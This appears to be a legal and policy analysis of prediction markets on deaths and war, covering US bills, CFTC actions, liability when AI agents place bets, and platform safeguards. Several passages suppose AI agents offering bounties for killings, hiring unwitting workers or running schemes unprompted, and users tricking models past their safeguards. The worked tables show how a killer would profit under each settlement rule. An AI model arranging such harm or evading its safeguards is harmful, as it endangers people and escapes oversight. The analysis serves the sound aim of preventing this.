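The test of what a contract will "principally" depend on is sensible but hard to apply to rulers. In the earlier example, Khamenei had a 4% chance of leaving office alive and a 20% chance of dying first. Death accounted for five-sixths of the total, so an exchange could not have listed a contract that covered his departure for any reason. In a calmer period, had the chance of death been only 3% and the chance of his leaving alive still 4%, death would have accounted for less than half and the listing would have been lawful. The Senate's version tests the contract when the exchange lists it, so the exchange could apparently have left it open as the American fleet gathered and the chance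 of death rose.

The spacecraft is one of Schiff's own examples. He told the Senate about a Polymarket contract on whether NASA's Artemis II mission would explode, in effect a bet on the astronauts' lives. But such a contract would not refer to any of the listed activities, and it would resolve on the explosion rather than the deaths. The March version would have covered it more clearly. The CFTC might still be able to use the Special Rule because sabotaging a rocket is a crime, although the contract would also pay out if the rocket exploded by accident.

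Schiff described the bill as "a targeted fix of a single pressing problem", and Curtis argued that nobody should have a financial incentive to profit from a death. Grigera Naón's *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill* (2026) reports that Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's chief executive, had called markets on conflict a "complicated question" in March but defended them as a useful source of information. No senator forced a recorded vote, so this defence evidently did not persuade the Senate. As discussed earlier, it is difficult to show that war markets give civilians useful information in time, which suggests that the ban would do little harm.

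The bill still has to pass the House, where members introduced a companion version in March. In June, before the Senate acted, a House panel advanced a partial ban on prediction markets (Roll Call, *House panel advances partial prediction market ban*, 2026). The latest House proposal would restrict who may trade rather than which contracts they may trade. On 2 December, Tupikova (2026) reported in *Crow, Levin Unveil Bill Barring Officials From Prediction Markets* that two House Democrats had announced a bill to bar the president, members of Congress and Supreme Court justices from prediction markets. That bill would reduce the conflict of interest for officials who can order a strike, but it wouldn't stop anyone else from betting on one.

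If the House does not pass the DEATH BETS Act before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and have criticised prediction markets more than Republicans have, so a reintroduced bill would probably have a good chance of passing.

The main rival is the U.S. Congress' *BETS OFF Act*. It would remove terrorism, assassination and war from the list of subjects on which the CFTC has discretion, and would ban any contract involving a "specified event" outright. Its sponsors worry at least as much about corruption as about violence. In the Office of Rep. Amo's *Amo, Murphy, Casar, Ansari Introduce Bicameral Bill*, they argue that betting on any event, such as the Super Bowl half-time show, is open to abuse if insiders know or control the outcome in advance. This argument fits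 the known cases well.

### The 2022 order against Polymarket

The DEATH BETS Act, the Special Rule, Regulation 40.11 and the BETS OFF Act's ban on listing all apply to entities registered with the CFTC. Contracts on killings are still illegal on unregistered venues, because an unregistered venue that serves the American public breaks the law whatever its contracts cover. But the law lacks a practical way to enforce its ban on a venue that ignores it.

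On 3 January 2022, the CFTC ordered Polymarket to pay $1.4 million and wind down its noncompliant markets after finding that it had offered more than 900 event markets without registering. The violation did not depend on what the contracts were about. Polymarket was then an American company with a known founder, so it could not ignore the order. It paid, and its offshore venue blocked visitors from the United States.

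The order protected some Americans from an unregistered venue, but many others got around the block. It did not prevent markets on war and death, because Polymarket's business grew abroad and took bets on the strikes against Iran and on Khamenei's removal. Several of the contracts that Schiff complained about on the Senate floor were also Polymarket's, including one on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. Those contracts were probably on the offshore venue, in which case his bill would not have removed them.

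The order gave Polymarket a reason to come back under US law, because it still wanted American customers. Regulators can put pressure even on the offshore business of a company that wants a licence in a large market, because the company has something to lose, but they have much less leverage over a venue that never plans to apply for one.

### State gambling laws

American states have their own gambling laws, some very broad. New Hampshire's definition covers risking something of value on a future event outside one's control, which describes nearly every event contract. But the CFTC argues that federal law overrides these laws on registered exchanges, and in 2026 a federal appeals court accepted that argument in a case Kalshi brought against New Jersey officials.

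An unregistered venue can't rely on this argument, because the override depends on registration. State gambling law therefore applies more clearly to an offshore venue than to Kalshi. But states have focused on the registered exchanges, which have offices, bank accounts and large sports businesses that compete with licensed bookmakers. A state that won a judgment against an offshore company might struggle to collect it.

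### Licensing and blocking in other countries

Most other countries treat a bet on a death or a war as gambling, and their regulators consider whether the venue has a licence before they consider the subject of the bet. In Great Britain, the Gambling Act 2005 defines betting broadly enough to include a wager on almost any event. A prediction market that serves British customers needs a licence from the Gambling Commission, as a betting exchange does, even if it is based abroad. The Act has no equivalent of the Special Rule's list of violent subjects, so the bets a licensed firm can offer depend more on its own rules and the conditions of its licence.

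Some event contracts could also count as binary options, financial products that pay either a fixed sum or nothing. The Financial Conduct Authority banned their sale to British retail customers in 2019. The European Union's markets regulator had introduced a temporary ban in 2018, which national regulators then replaced with their own bans. These bans apply much more clearly to products tied to financial prices and similar measures than to a bet on a politician's death, which is more likely to come under gambling law.

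The European Union has no common gambling licence, so each member state has to deal with an offshore venue separately. After France's gambling regulator began examining Polymarket in November 2024, the company stopped French users from trading. Belgium and Poland blocked its website soon afterwards, and so did Singapore. In February 2026 the Dutch regulator ordered the company to stop serving people in the Netherlands or face weekly fines.

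These measures have limited Polymarket's market, since it has restricted users in several countries instead of fighting every regulator. But they haven't stopped it from growing. Its offshore venue traded $9 billion in April 2026, after most of these blocks were in place, so a venue shut out of a dozen countries can still be large enough to run deep markets on a war. The total doesn't show how many traders were evading a block, because many countries had not imposed one.

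### Orders against markets that nobody runs

A regulator can fine Polymarket because a company runs it. On a permissionless market, one group may own the website that displays the event contracts, while nobody owns the smart contracts. Blocking the website makes the market harder to find and will stop most casual bettors, but the smart contracts keep running and can still pay out. An AI agent that uses its wallet to trade directly with the smart contracts may not need the website.

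Some newer systems have more parties that a regulator could try to hold responsible. On Hyperliquid, a regulator could try to identify the firms that list event contracts, or the validators who approve the templates.

A reasonable objection to the DEATH BETS Act is that banning such contracts on registered exchanges may push some bettors towards venues that don't verify identities. Kalshi verifies its customers' identities, so it is already a poor place for a killer to collect winnings, and closing its markets removes the contracts that are least useful for paying for a murder. But this objection doesn't account for how traders connect one market to another.

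Suppose a contract on a politician's death trades at $0.02 on a large registered exchange, and someone offshore will pay $0.03. A trader can buy on the exchange, sell an equivalent contract offshore and keep a cent per share, before fees, whether or not the politician dies. The trader will repeat this until the prices meet, so the offshore buyer can in effect bet against traders on the registered exchange without dealing with it. An anonymous killer could then collect a larger payout if the legal market were deeper.

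A domestic ban cuts off that supply, which is a good reason to have one even if it never reaches the offshore venue. But it can't remove the money already offshore, and Polymarket's main contract on Khamenei drew about twice as much as Kalshi's.

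## Who is liable when an agent places the bet?

A ban on listing a contract leaves open who is responsible if someone dies because of it. The person who commits the violence is guilty of murder, even if a program offered the money or they never knew who was paying. People further from the act are harder to convict, because criminal law depends heavily on intent, and an operator can set an agent to work without intending a crime.

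### What the law on hired murder requires

The main US statute is the federal murder-for-hire law, which, as reproduced in OpenJurist's *18 USC 1958*, covers anyone who uses the mail or "any facility of interstate or foreign commerce" intending that someone commit a murder in return for money or a promise of money. FindLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 1958* defines a facility to include any means of communication, and the payment as anything whose main significance is economic, so an internet connection and stablecoins meet these definitions.

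Prosecutors can also use three more general offences:

| Offence | Required intent | Is an agreement necessary? | Must anyone die? | Longest sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder-for-hire | That someone commit a murder for payment | The money must be the price of the murder | No | 10 years; 20 if someone is injured; life or death if someone dies |
| Solicitation | That another person commit a violent federal crime | No | No | 20 years for the gravest crimes |
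| Conspiracy to murder | That the murder take place | Yes, between at least two people | No | Life |
| Aiding and abetting | That the crime succeed | No, but the person must help or encourage it | Someone must at least attempt the crime | The same as the killer's |

An AI agent isn't legally a person, so an operator can't conspire with one. Telling an agent to arrange a killing also doesn't count as soliciting "another person", at least until the agent's message reaches a human. Another federal provision covers most of these cases, because it punishes someone who wilfully causes a criminal act as if they had committed it themselves.

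English law reaches a similar result through the doctrine of the innocent agent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) illustrates it with an old case. A man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she gave it to their child, not knowing it was poisoned. The child died, and the husband was guilty of murder but the wife was not. A worker whom an AI agent hires to rent a van or photograph a building could be in the wife's position. Krook adds that a worker who suspects a crime and avoids asking questions may still be guilty.

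The murder-for-hire law covers only murders that break US state or federal law, so it often would not apply when a foreigner murders a foreign leader abroad. A separate statute covers conspiracies formed in the United States to kill people abroad, but a conspiracy requires at least two people.

### The agent's acts and the operator's intent

Operators generally can't get out of a bet by saying the software placed it. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which electronic agents can form a binding contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, but only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person being bound.

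Linklaters, a law firm, bases the operator's responsibility on ordinary agency law, in which a business is responsible for what others do on its behalf. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law instead treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. The difference can matter because an employer can sometimes avoid liability for an employee who acted far outside the job, which is harder to do with a tool.

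Since January 2026, California has barred defendants in civil cases who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. In June 2026, a German court ruled that Google was liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves, as Schneier (2026) reported in *AI and Liability*.

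These rules attribute an agent's acts to its operator, but a murder charge also requires proof of the operator's intent. An operator who tells an agent to offer a bounty for a politician's death has that intent, and the instruction is the best evidence of it. The case is harder to prove if the operator only has the agent bet heavily at long odds that the politician will live. The defence would say, as Jim Bell did of his donors, that the money was for a correct prediction. Some appeals courts have held that murder-for-hire requires an exchange in which both sides understand the money as payment for the murder. A bet with a stranger may not meet that test, although messages urging people to kill the politician and collect would greatly help prosecutors.

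An operator who only wants to make money faces much less legal risk. Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and later finds that it has set up a pyramid scheme with hired workers. Krook concludes that neither the user nor the developer is guilty under English law, because neither intended a crime. The same reasoning would apply if the agent had offered money for a killing.

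Krook considers five scenarios with four parties in each and finds clear liability in only one of the 20 outcomes, where the user meant to commit the crime. This count overstates the liability gap, because five of the outcomes concern the agent itself, which can't be liable, and several others depend on what a person knew. Krook also writes that a user who plans one crime may be liable for a more serious one of the same kind if they foresaw it as possible. The UK Supreme Court narrowed that rule in *R v Jogee* (2016), and foresight is now only evidence of intent.

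An operator's legal position can change while the agent is running. Suppose the operator sees in the logs that the agent has offered $25,000 for a killing, and leaves the offer open. Courts are reluctant to punish people for doing nothing, but many make an exception for someone who created the danger. A jury could also infer that the operator now wanted the killing to happen.

Operators whose agents bet only that a politician will survive have not committed this kind of crime. They want the politician to live, and they have made no agreement with anyone who wants otherwise.

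### Recklessness and negligence

If prosecutors can't prove intent, they may be able to prove recklessness, which means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Most US states punish reckless killing as manslaughter. But no agent is known to have arranged a killing, so an operator could plausibly say they never considered the risk. The killer's free choice may also break the chain of causation between the operator's conduct and the death.

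Negligence is easier to prove because it covers risks that a person failed to notice but should have. It normally leads to damages rather than prison. One common test, which Krook mentions, compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. On this test, skipping the precaution is negligent if

*P* × *L* > *B*,

where *P* is the reduction in the chance of harm, *L* is the size of the loss and *B* is the cost of the precaution.

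The 10,000 agents in the example each bet $98 on a politician's survival and together raised the chance of a killing from 0.5% to 3%, so each agent's share of the increase is 0.00025 percentage points. If a court valued a life at $10 million, that share would represent $25 of expected harm. The operator would give up only $1.50 of expected profit by not betting, so the bet looks negligent on this test.

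A lawsuit would probably still fail, because the victim's family would normally have to show that the death would not have happened without a particular operator's bet, and the bounty would have been almost as large without that bet. An operator who ran all 10,000 agents would be much easier to sue.

Krook expects negligence to cover more cases as the dangers of agents become common knowledge. He also suggests a law modelled on Britain's Animals Act 1971, under which someone who keeps a dangerous animal is liable for the damage it does, however careful they were. An operator who knowingly ran an agent with a criminal record or no safeguards would be liable in the same way. Krook acknowledges that such a law would do little about an agent's first offence.

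### Traders who cause the event or keep quiet

A trader who causes an event might also have violated CFTC Rule 180.1, which prohibits manipulative schemes, misleading statements and other deceit in connection with swaps and certain other commodity transactions. The rule, adopted in 2011 and modelled on the main US rule against securities fraud, covers reckless as well as intentional conduct.

The rule clearly fits some of the known tactics. A forged correction to a missile report is a false statement, and tampering with a weather sensor deceives everyone who relies on its readings. Trading on an employer's secrets can also break the rule, and the charges against Van Dyke are partly based on that idea.

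It is less clear that a trader who bets on a death and then commits the murder has deceived anyone. The contract was on whether the person would die, and the person did. Rule 180.1 creates no general duty to tell other traders what one knows, and the killer's plan is not information taken from someone else. The CFTC could argue that secretly fixing the result of a bet is a manipulative scheme, much as fixing a boxing match is. That reading seems reasonable, but no court appears to have ruled on it for a violent event. A companion rule, 180.2, covers price manipulation, but the CFTC would have to prove intent to create an artificial price, and $1 is the correct price once the person is dead.

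When software places the orders, a court can look for intent in the operator's instructions. Michael Coscia, a futures trader, commissioned a program that placed large orders and cancelled them before anyone could accept them. A jury convicted him in 2015, and an appeals court upheld the verdict, relying partly on what he had asked his programmer to build. If an operator only tells a language model to make money, the instructions contain no such evidence of intent.

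The Commodity Exchange Act makes people liable for what any "agent, or other person" does on their behalf, regardless of their own intent. But the words "other person" suggest that Congress was thinking of human agents. Rule 180.1 also may not apply if event contracts are not swaps, which is one of the questions in Van Dyke's trial.

Ordinary speculators who buy "yes" shares in a death are unlikely to be liable for murder, because they have neither helped the killer nor agreed to anything. The same is often true of someone who learns of a planned attack, buys shares and stays silent. Most American states impose no general duty to report a planned crime, and the federal offence of concealing a felony applies only to someone who actively hides a felony that has already happened. Germany does make it a crime not to report a planned murder. In much of the United States, a trader who profits from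 silence is more likely to be charged with fraud than over the death.

### Model developers and wallet providers

A developer that releases a general-purpose model doesn't intend any particular murder, so aiding and abetting would be hard to prove. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in a terrorist attack sued social media companies for helping the group behind it. The US Supreme Court rejected the claim because the companies, though they knew the group used their services, had offered those services to everyone and had given the attack no special help. The case concerned a civil anti-terrorism law, but similar reasoning would protect most model developers and wallet providers.

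A custodial wallet company would be more exposed to liability if police warned it about a specific bounty and it kept signing the payments, because it would know about the crime and could stop its own part in it. A company that only publishes wallet software, and never holds a key, usually neither knows about the crime nor is able to stop the payments.

Negligence and product liability give victims a better chance against developers. Krook notes that a developer might argue a user broke the chain of causation by tricking the model into ignoring its safeguards. He thinks this defence should be available only to developers who had strong safeguards, because otherwise a company could build a weak system and blame its users.

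The Trump administration prefers this kind of lawsuit to new safety rules. "The creators are liable for what they build and generate," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September. In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, as saying that an agent might do something for which a person could be prosecuted, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Weil is probably right about criminal law when the operator meant no harm, but he may be too pessimistic about civil suits, in which victims don't have to prove intent.

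Members of Congress have proposed several ways to fill the gap:

- The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would apply product liability law to AI systems. It would let attorneys general and private individuals sue developers over defective design or a failure to warn, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee.
- The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by agents, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported in October. A Chinese-language report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, adds that it would cover developers who lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that their agents could hack.
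- The CLAIM Act, a draft from Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Stanciuc reports that developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care.

The Hawley-Murphy bill deals with hacking, so it wouldn't cover an agent that used its own wallet to offer a bounty. The CLAIM Act would probably help a victim's family more, because they wouldn't have to show what the developer did wrong. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne suggests that negligence may be an inadequate basis for compensation if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk from agents. But strict liability could make a developer pay for a killing that a determined operator arranged, and it would be hard to enforce against an anonymous publisher of a free model.

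### People who write or run unstoppable code

The developers of a permissionless market may have no power over the contracts that its users create. Three US cases give some idea of how courts would treat such developers, though none of the cases was about violence.

The first concerned a trading system on Ethereum that let users bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. In 2021 its founders transferred control to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group whose members make decisions by voting with crypto tokens. The DAO later renamed itself Ooki DAO. The CFTC sued it in September 2022 for running an unregistered trading business, and delivered the legal papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum.

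In June 2023 a federal judge in California entered a default judgment in *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*, holding that the DAO was a "person" that could be liable under the Commodity Exchange Act. He fined it $643,542 and ordered it to shut down its website. The judgment stands, but it is a weak precedent because nobody appeared in court for the DAO. It also left open how much an individual token holder might have to pay.

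*Van Loon v. Treasury* had the opposite outcome. Tornado Cash is a mixer, a set of smart contracts that pools users' cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't easily tell whose money is whose. The US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, and several users sued. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that smart contracts nobody can change are not "property" that the Treasury can block, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, as Crypto Valley Journal reported. The court reasoned that nobody can own such code or keep others from using it. The ruling interprets one sanctions law and doesn't protect code that somebody can still alter.

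Prosecutors also charged one of the mixer's developers, Roman Storm. In August 2025 a jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. The judge has set a retrial on those two charges for 26 April 2027, and Storm's request for an acquittal is pending, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). The conviction carries up to five years in prison, says the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supports him.

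The group overstated the risk when it warned the court that upholding the verdict would let the government prosecute any developer whose code others misuse. Prosecutors relied on what Storm did after the code was public, including running a website that made the mixer easy to use. The Justice Department also said in August 2025 that writing code without ill intent is not a crime. Someone who holds customers' money has much less protection. In September 2026 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who operated the mixer Bitcoin Fog (Law360, *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*).

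If a user adds a contract on a judge's death to a permissionless market, a developer who published the code and had no further involvement would be hard to convict of any crime connected with the death. A developer who still runs the website, collects fees or can alter the contracts is in a weaker legal position, especially after learning about the contract. Even with that knowledge, leaving the contract on the website doesn't prove that the developer intended the judge to be killed.

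Regulators would have an easier case over the market itself. In the Ooki case, the CFTC had to show only that the DAO had offered trading without registering, not that anybody meant harm. It could bring the same charge against a group that votes on how a permissionless market runs, whatever its contracts are about. Token holders who settle disputes face another risk, since a vote to pay out on a murder could look like help for the murderer, particularly if they had promised that vote in advance.

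### When no operator can be found

Marino and Juels warn that victims may have no clear recourse if an agent is anonymous and nobody can disable it. In Krook's scenario, the user is unknown, which also makes it hard to show that the developer was at fault, because without the user's instructions nobody can tell whether the agent followed or exceeded them. Often the only identifiable human is the person the agent hired, so the police have a strong incentive to blame that person, even if that person knew little. A hired person who committed the murder deserves the blame, but the victim's family is unlikely to collect much by suing them.

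The money may be easier to reach than the operator. US prosecutors can bring a civil forfeiture case against property involved in a crime without charging anyone, and *Van Loon* doesn't prevent this, because tokens can be property even if the code that holds them is not. A stablecoin issuer or an exchange can carry out a forfeiture order, but for bitcoin the government needs the private key. State compensation funds can pay crime victims even if no culprit is found, but usually tens of thousands of dollars at most.

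According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Hadfield and Koh have described two ways to make sure someone can pay. The law could tie every agent to a responsible human, or it could make agents legal persons with their own assets to pay judgments. Krook describes a variant by Arbel, Salib and Goldstein in which a person's agents would belong to a kind of company that could sign contracts and that courts could fine or bankrupt.

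Krook opposes punishing the agents themselves, because anyone could start a new copy. If the law required an agent to hold assets before it could operate, victims would at least have something to claim. But an operator who wanted to stay hidden would not register the agent, and a smart contract holding a bounty would pay the killer whether or not the agent that created it had a legal identity.

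## What can market platforms do?

A prosecution usually starts after somebody has died, but platforms can act earlier. They choose which contracts to list and how to settle them. Most also decide who may trade, how much traders may bet and when winners are paid.

### Refusing to list the contract

Kalshi says it refuses contracts tied directly to death, and in March 2026 it said on X that it doesn't allow war markets either, according to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Publishes Enhanced Market Integrity Rules for US, DeFi Platforms*. Bloomberg's *Polymarket’s War Bets Draw Lawmaker Backlash and Legal Scrutiny* (2026) reported that most platforms had barred war markets by January, but Polymarket hadn't. Within days of the first strikes on Iran, Polymarket opened more than a dozen contracts on the conflict, including some on Houthi strikes against Israel, according to Bloomberg's *War Bets Expand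 on Prediction Markets as DC Backlash Mounts* (2026).

Polymarket has limits, but it seems to set them case by case, after a contract has gone live. In April it removed a market on the fate of a missing American airman whose plane had gone down over Iran, and said it "should not have been posted" (Fortune, 2026). It also removed a contract on the detonation of a nuclear weapon, but only after people had traded nearly $1 million on it in a few hours, according to 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026*.

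Listing rules are harder to enforce on platforms where users write the contracts. Xmarket's *guidance for running a market* allows action against markets that "encourage or meaningfully facilitate terrorism, abuse, or violence". But Xmarket aims to be lenient and usually just hides a doubtful market from its listings, so casual visitors don't see it but anyone with the link can still bet.

When a platform refuses a contract, honest traders lose a forecast and a way to hedge. That loss is small for a contract on a murder but larger for one on whether a president will leave office. The bigger problem is that traders can find a substitute. At the end of August 2025, rumours spread that Donald Trump had died. Neither Kalshi nor Polymarket had a contract on whether he would leave office that year, so people bet on the closest available contract. White's *Trump Jr.-advised prediction markets invite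 bets on president’s demise* reports that Kalshi's price for JD Vance ceasing to be vice president rose from about 6% to more than 15%. That contract would pay if Vance became president, but its title mentioned neither Trump nor death, so a platform that screens only titles would miss it.

### Three carve-outs on one contract

Many venues want to list contracts on leaders leaving office, but they disagree on how to settle them if the leader dies. Kalshi settled its Khamenei market at the last traded price. Gemini, another registered exchange, had a contract on whether he would remain in office and settled it as an ordinary "no" when he was killed. PredictIt, a small market that operates under a CFTC exemption for research, settled its contract as "yes". Breen compares these settlements in *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*. Kalshi had also been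 inconsistent across its own contracts. In 2025, White found a carve-out for death in its contract on the Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook but none in its contract on the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell.

More venues may soon add carve-outs because the CFTC's proposed rule would otherwise treat many of these contracts as involving assassination. Cleary Gottlieb's *Prediction Markets for Those Who Don’t Predict (and Those Who Do)* (2026) advises that exchanges may need explicit terms to avoid a review.

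For example, a trader could buy 100,000 "yes" shares at $0.20 each, for $20,000, in the contract on whether a minister leaves office by 30 June, and then kill the minister. The table shows the trader's profit or loss under each rule, assuming the price was still $0.20 just before the death. It also shows what a killer would make by selling the "yes" shares at $0.60 during the first confused reports, or by holding 100,000 "no" shares bought at $0.80.

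| If the minister is killed | "Yes" held to settlement | "Yes" sold early at $0.60 | "No" held to settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carve-out: "yes" pays $1 | +$80,000 | +$40,000 | −$80,000 |
| "Yes" pays nothing | −$20,000 | +$40,000 | +$20,000 |
| All stakes refunded | $0 | $0 if the venue reverses the sale, otherwise +$40,000 | $0 |
| Last price before death | $0 | +$40,000 | $0 |

If a market on whether a minister will leave office doesn't count a killing as leaving, "yes" pays nothing when the minister is killed. This is the harshest rule for a killer who bet on "yes", but it rewards one who bet on "no". If everyone expects the minister to resign tomorrow, a "no" share might cost only $0.05. Someone could then buy 100,000 of them for $5,000, kill the minister tonight and make $95,000. A venue could remove this incentive by paying neither side and giving the money away, but honest traders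 would then lose their whole stakes.

A refund removes the profit from holding either side, but it helps anyone whose bet is going badly. If "yes" has fallen to $0.05, the trader's shares are worth $5,000, and a killing would trigger a refund of the original $20,000. The pot also can't cover every refund once shares have changed hands at a different price. If the trader sells a share to a newcomer for $0.60, and the holder of the matching "no" share paid $0.80, the two are owed $1.40, but the pot contains only $1. The missing $0.40 is the trader's profit, so the venue must recover it or cover the shortfall itself. An exchange with customer accounts can try to recover the money, but a smart contract generally can't.

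Settling at the last price works well if neither rumours of the attack nor the trader's own buying has raised it. But if either pushes "yes" to $0.60 before the minister dies, the shares settle for $60,000. Kalshi's Rule 6.3(e), in force since 17 March 2026, addresses this by letting the exchange use the last price before traders knew of or expected the circumstances that led to the death. If no price seems fair, a committee sets one, and nobody can appeal, according to PredictionDesk's *Kalshi puts death in the fine print*. Honest traders therefore can't be sure in advance what price their shares will settle at if someone dies.

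The rule has at least two gaps. It applies when the dead person is the contract's "primary subject", so it apparently would not cover the Vance contract, which Trump's death would have triggered. Also, the carve-out in the Khamenei contract, as quoted by InGame, applied only if the leader left office "solely because they have died". The contract could still have paid $1 a share if an attack had driven him from office by wounding or frightening him.

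None of the settlement rules affects a trader who has already sold. The buyer at $0.60 might know that something has happened to the minister but not what, or might not have read the carve-out. Breen reports that trading on Khamenei continued between the first rumours and Kalshi's pause, and that a well-known trader called Domer said the exchange should have paused sooner and unwound every trade in between. Domer was right, because settling at the last price before the attack and cancelling all later trades leaves a killer with the least money. Applying this rule to every death is also easier than applying it only to killings, because nobody has to prove how the person died.

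### Checking who is trading

An exchange that knows its customers' names can give the police a list of who profited from a death, which raises *c*, the cost of acting. Polymarket's offshore venue requires only an email address or a crypto wallet, although the company says it asks its highest-volume traders for more information. Those extra questions reach professional traders but miss someone who needs to win only once. In May 2026, according to ForkLog, a Polymarket engineer said the company would check identities only for the closed test of a new product and had no plan to end anonymous trading.

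Some venues use identity checks to keep insiders out. DeFi Rate reports that Kalshi plans to block athletes, coaches and officials from markets on their own leagues, and candidates from markets on their own campaigns. This can work because it is possible to list those people, but nobody has a similar list of people who might shoot a minister.

Identity checks reduce honest traders' privacy somewhat and exclude people without the right documents, and a licence doesn't guarantee that the checks work. According to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation summarised in *WSJ: Polymarket Dropped a Laundering Control* (Tupikova, 2026), a payment processor was rejecting more than 80% of the deposits at Polymarket's US venue as fraudulent in February 2026, and the compliance chief resigned after writing up the problem. The Associated Press reports that the company has since hired a new compliance chief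 and former Justice Department and FBI officials.

### Limiting the size of a bet

Until 2023 Kalshi limited each member to $25,000 in every contract, according to Kalshi's *Rulebook Amendment Regarding Position Limits* (2023). It later allowed much larger positions in some markets, raising the limit in one contract on a financial index from $25,000 to $7 million. In November 2024 Kalshi added "position accountability" rules, under which an exchange can typically question a large holder instead of enforcing a fixed cap.

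To discourage violence, a limit has to apply to the payout and not just the stake. PredictIt, for example, originally let each trader put $850 into a contract. At $0.02 a share, $850 buys 42,500 shares, which pay $42,500 if the event happens. If the $850 limit applied to the payout instead, a killer who bought at that price could make a profit of at most $833.

Limits on each person require identity checks, because anyone can create many blockchain addresses, but a limit on the whole contract doesn't need them. If a smart contract stops issuing shares once $50,000 is at stake, all the "yes" holders together can collect no more than $50,000, so a sponsor can't turn the market into a million-dollar bounty. On a permissionless market, however, anyone can get around this limit by creating more copies of the contract. Limits also affect honest traders, since a firm with a large exposure can't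 fully hedge it and a well-informed trader can't move the price as far as the evidence warrants.

### Watching for suspicious trades

Polymarket looks for wallets that share a source of funds, trade at similar times and sizes, or withdraw to the same place. It opens an investigation when at least two independent sources point to the same wallet or market. The company says it has made more than 100 referrals to law enforcement, including the one that led to the charges against Van Dyke. In March 2026 it also banned trading by anyone with enough authority or influence to affect a market's outcome. This rule gives the company clear grounds to act against a would-be killer, even though such a person won't obey it.

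This surveillance doesn't seem to have stopped most informed trading. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) analysed all of Polymarket's settled markets and found that long shots, which should usually lose, won 52% of the time in military markets. Many of these bets may have depended on the same few operations, which would make the figure weaker evidence of insider trading, but it is still hard to explain without some insiders.

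Finding a killer is much harder than finding a group of insiders. Suppose 100,000 people trade on a politician's future and one of them plans to murder him. Software that catches 99% of killers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would probably flag the killer and about 1,000 innocent people. The platform could review those accounts, but it couldn't fairly seize their money or send the police to 1,000 homes. The list is far more useful after a murder, when investigators can narrow it to the people who won their bets.

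### Rules for automated traders

Registered exchanges already connect most bots to a person. Kalshi's rulebook in January 2025 defined an authorised trader as a natural person, so an AI agent would have to trade through the account of someone whose identity the exchange had checked. Programs place orders through an application programming interface (API), and the exchange can cancel their access or limit how many orders they send. Polymarket's offshore venue also has an API and monitors for "automated abuse", but an agent there can trade from a wallet whose owner has never shown an identity document.

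Older financial markets go further and require labels on orders. CME Group, the largest US futures exchange company, requires traders to mark each order as manual or automated. European Union law requires labels that identify the algorithm and the person responsible for it. In 2015 the CFTC proposed to make some automated traders register, but it withdrew the plan in 2020 and instead told exchanges to guard against disruption from electronic trading. None of these rules was written with language models in mind, and an "automated" label doesn't distinguish an AI agent from a simple script.

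Labeling agent accounts would still help with the 10,000 agents that each bet $98 on a politician's survival. The platform could see how much of the "no" side came from agents and cap that total before it became a large bounty. It could also require people to place every order by hand in contracts on political leaders. This rule would widen the gap between buying and selling prices for honest traders, because programs post many of the offers. It would also make the market shallower, which would limit how much a killer could win by betting on the death.

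Labels and registration do little to stop an operator who intends harm, because the operator can leave an agent unlabeled and unregistered. A platform can reject orders from unregistered agents only if it can tell which orders come from agents, and a blockchain doesn't show that.

### Holding back the winnings

A venue can also delay payment after a suspicious death and keep the winnings if the police find that the winner was responsible. In the example without a carve-out, killing the minister raises the value of the trader's shares from $20,000 to $100,000, a gain of $80,000. A 50% chance that the venue will withhold the money reduces the shares' average value after a killing to $50,000, and the gain to $30,000.

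The delay costs honest winners little. At 5% annual interest, waiting 30 days for $100 costs about $0.41, although some people will need the money sooner. Thirty days would have been long enough in the Dortmund case, because police arrested the bomber after ten days. It would have been too short in Van Dyke's case, because prosecutors didn't charge him until April, more than three months after the raid. But people noticed his trades within days, so a venue could have extended the hold on his account.

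A registered exchange needs clear authority to hold winnings after a killing. Kalshi has used its emergency powers to change contract terms during a government shutdown, and in 2025 it filed a separate rule on cancelling trades. However, in July 2026 the CFTC suspended one of Kalshi's emergency rules and ordered it to fulfil the affected trades normally. The order cites a lawsuit by Michigan's attorney general and has nothing to do with violence, but it shows that the regulator can overrule an exchange that interferes with trades. An exchange that wants to hold winnings would do better to write that authority into its contracts beforehand.

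### Letting the oracle void a market

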